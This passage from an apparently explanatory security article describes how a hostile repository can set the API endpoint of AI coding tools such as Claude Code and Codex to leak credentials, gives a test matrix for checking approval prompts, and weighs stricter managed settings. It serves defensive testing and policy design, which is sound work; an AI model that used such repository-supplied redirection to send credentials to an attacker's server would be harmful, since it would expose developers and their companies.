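| New folder that names the test server; tester declines | The prompt names the server, and nothing arrives |
| Folder trusted earlier, with the address added later; tester declines | The same |
| Address changed during a session; tester declines | The same, before the next request |
| Scripted run without advance approval | The tool stops with an error that names the server, and nothing arrives |
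| Tester approves the server | The request arrives with the disposable credential |

A tool that rejects repository addresses outright, as Codex does, also passes the first four runs if nothing reaches the test server. For the last run, the tester sets the address in that tool's user file. This run serves as a control, since a broken connection or a mistyped address would otherwise look like a pass.

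After the test, the tester revokes the credential and confirms that the provider rejects it. The team should repeat the test when it updates the tool, since a redesign can remove a warning or change when it appears. Based on Backslash Security's results, Claude Code 2.1.220 would fail the trusted-folder and scripted-mode runs, at least without a managed policy.

A prompt that passes this test may still not protect people who approve it without reading it. The test also doesn't cover a hostile account on an allowed host, because the test server has its own host name.

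### The costs of a stricter setting

Prompt fatigue is the most obvious drawback, but developers who use the default address or a managed gateway would see no extra prompts. Others would see one for each new combination of credential and host. Claude Code already has a comparable prompt. According to Anthropic, it asks once in an interactive session before an API key replaces the user's subscription, but in scripted mode it uses the key without asking.

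More seriously, the prompt might not stop users from approving a dangerous address. Few testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a clearly dangerous command, and an unfamiliar host name looks much less alarming. This is a good reason to reject by default any address that comes from a repository, as Codex does, and prompt only for addresses from the user's own settings. Rejection also protects people who don't read prompts.

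The rule would break some existing setups. A team that keeps its gateway address in the repository would have to move it to managed settings or to each developer's user file, and its automated builds would stop until someone approved the host for them. A vendor could warn users for a few releases before enforcing the rule. The error message should include the rejected host and where to approve it, or developers may disable the check to get their work done.

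Strict managed settings can also lock out legitimate users. If allowedProviders contains no name that Claude Code recognises, Claude Code refuses every provider, so a typo in a one-entry list could stop everyone at a company from using it. Anthropic also warns that combining a gateway credential with certain forced-login settings prevents developers from starting Claude Code. Refusing to start is the right response to an unclear security policy, but administrators should try each change on a few machines first.

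A policy that permits one gateway also reduces developers' choice of provider. With a pinned address, a developer can't point Claude Code at a local model, even for code that is too sensitive to leave the machine. The company can allow a second tool for that purpose or offer a model on its own servers through the gateway. It also needs a plan for a gateway failure, since developers can't connect directly to the provider.

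Central control makes the gateway and the managed settings more valuable targets. A malicious release of gateway software such as LiteLLM can expose every developer whose company gateway installs it, and developers have no other route if all traffic must go through that gateway. An attacker who can edit the managed settings can redirect the whole company's traffic at once. Companies should therefore restrict who can change the endpoint address and require a second person to approve each change. Anthropic provides audit records of changes to server-delivered settings, including who made each one. If the settings are in a file on each machine, the company has to keep its own record of changes.

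For a company with many developers and access to valuable systems, these drawbacks seem worth accepting. Freelancers and open-source maintainers often have no administrator to set a policy for them, and they are also the most likely to open a stranger's repository. They depend on the tool's default behaviour, so the vendor would have to build the address check into the tool and turn it on for everyone.
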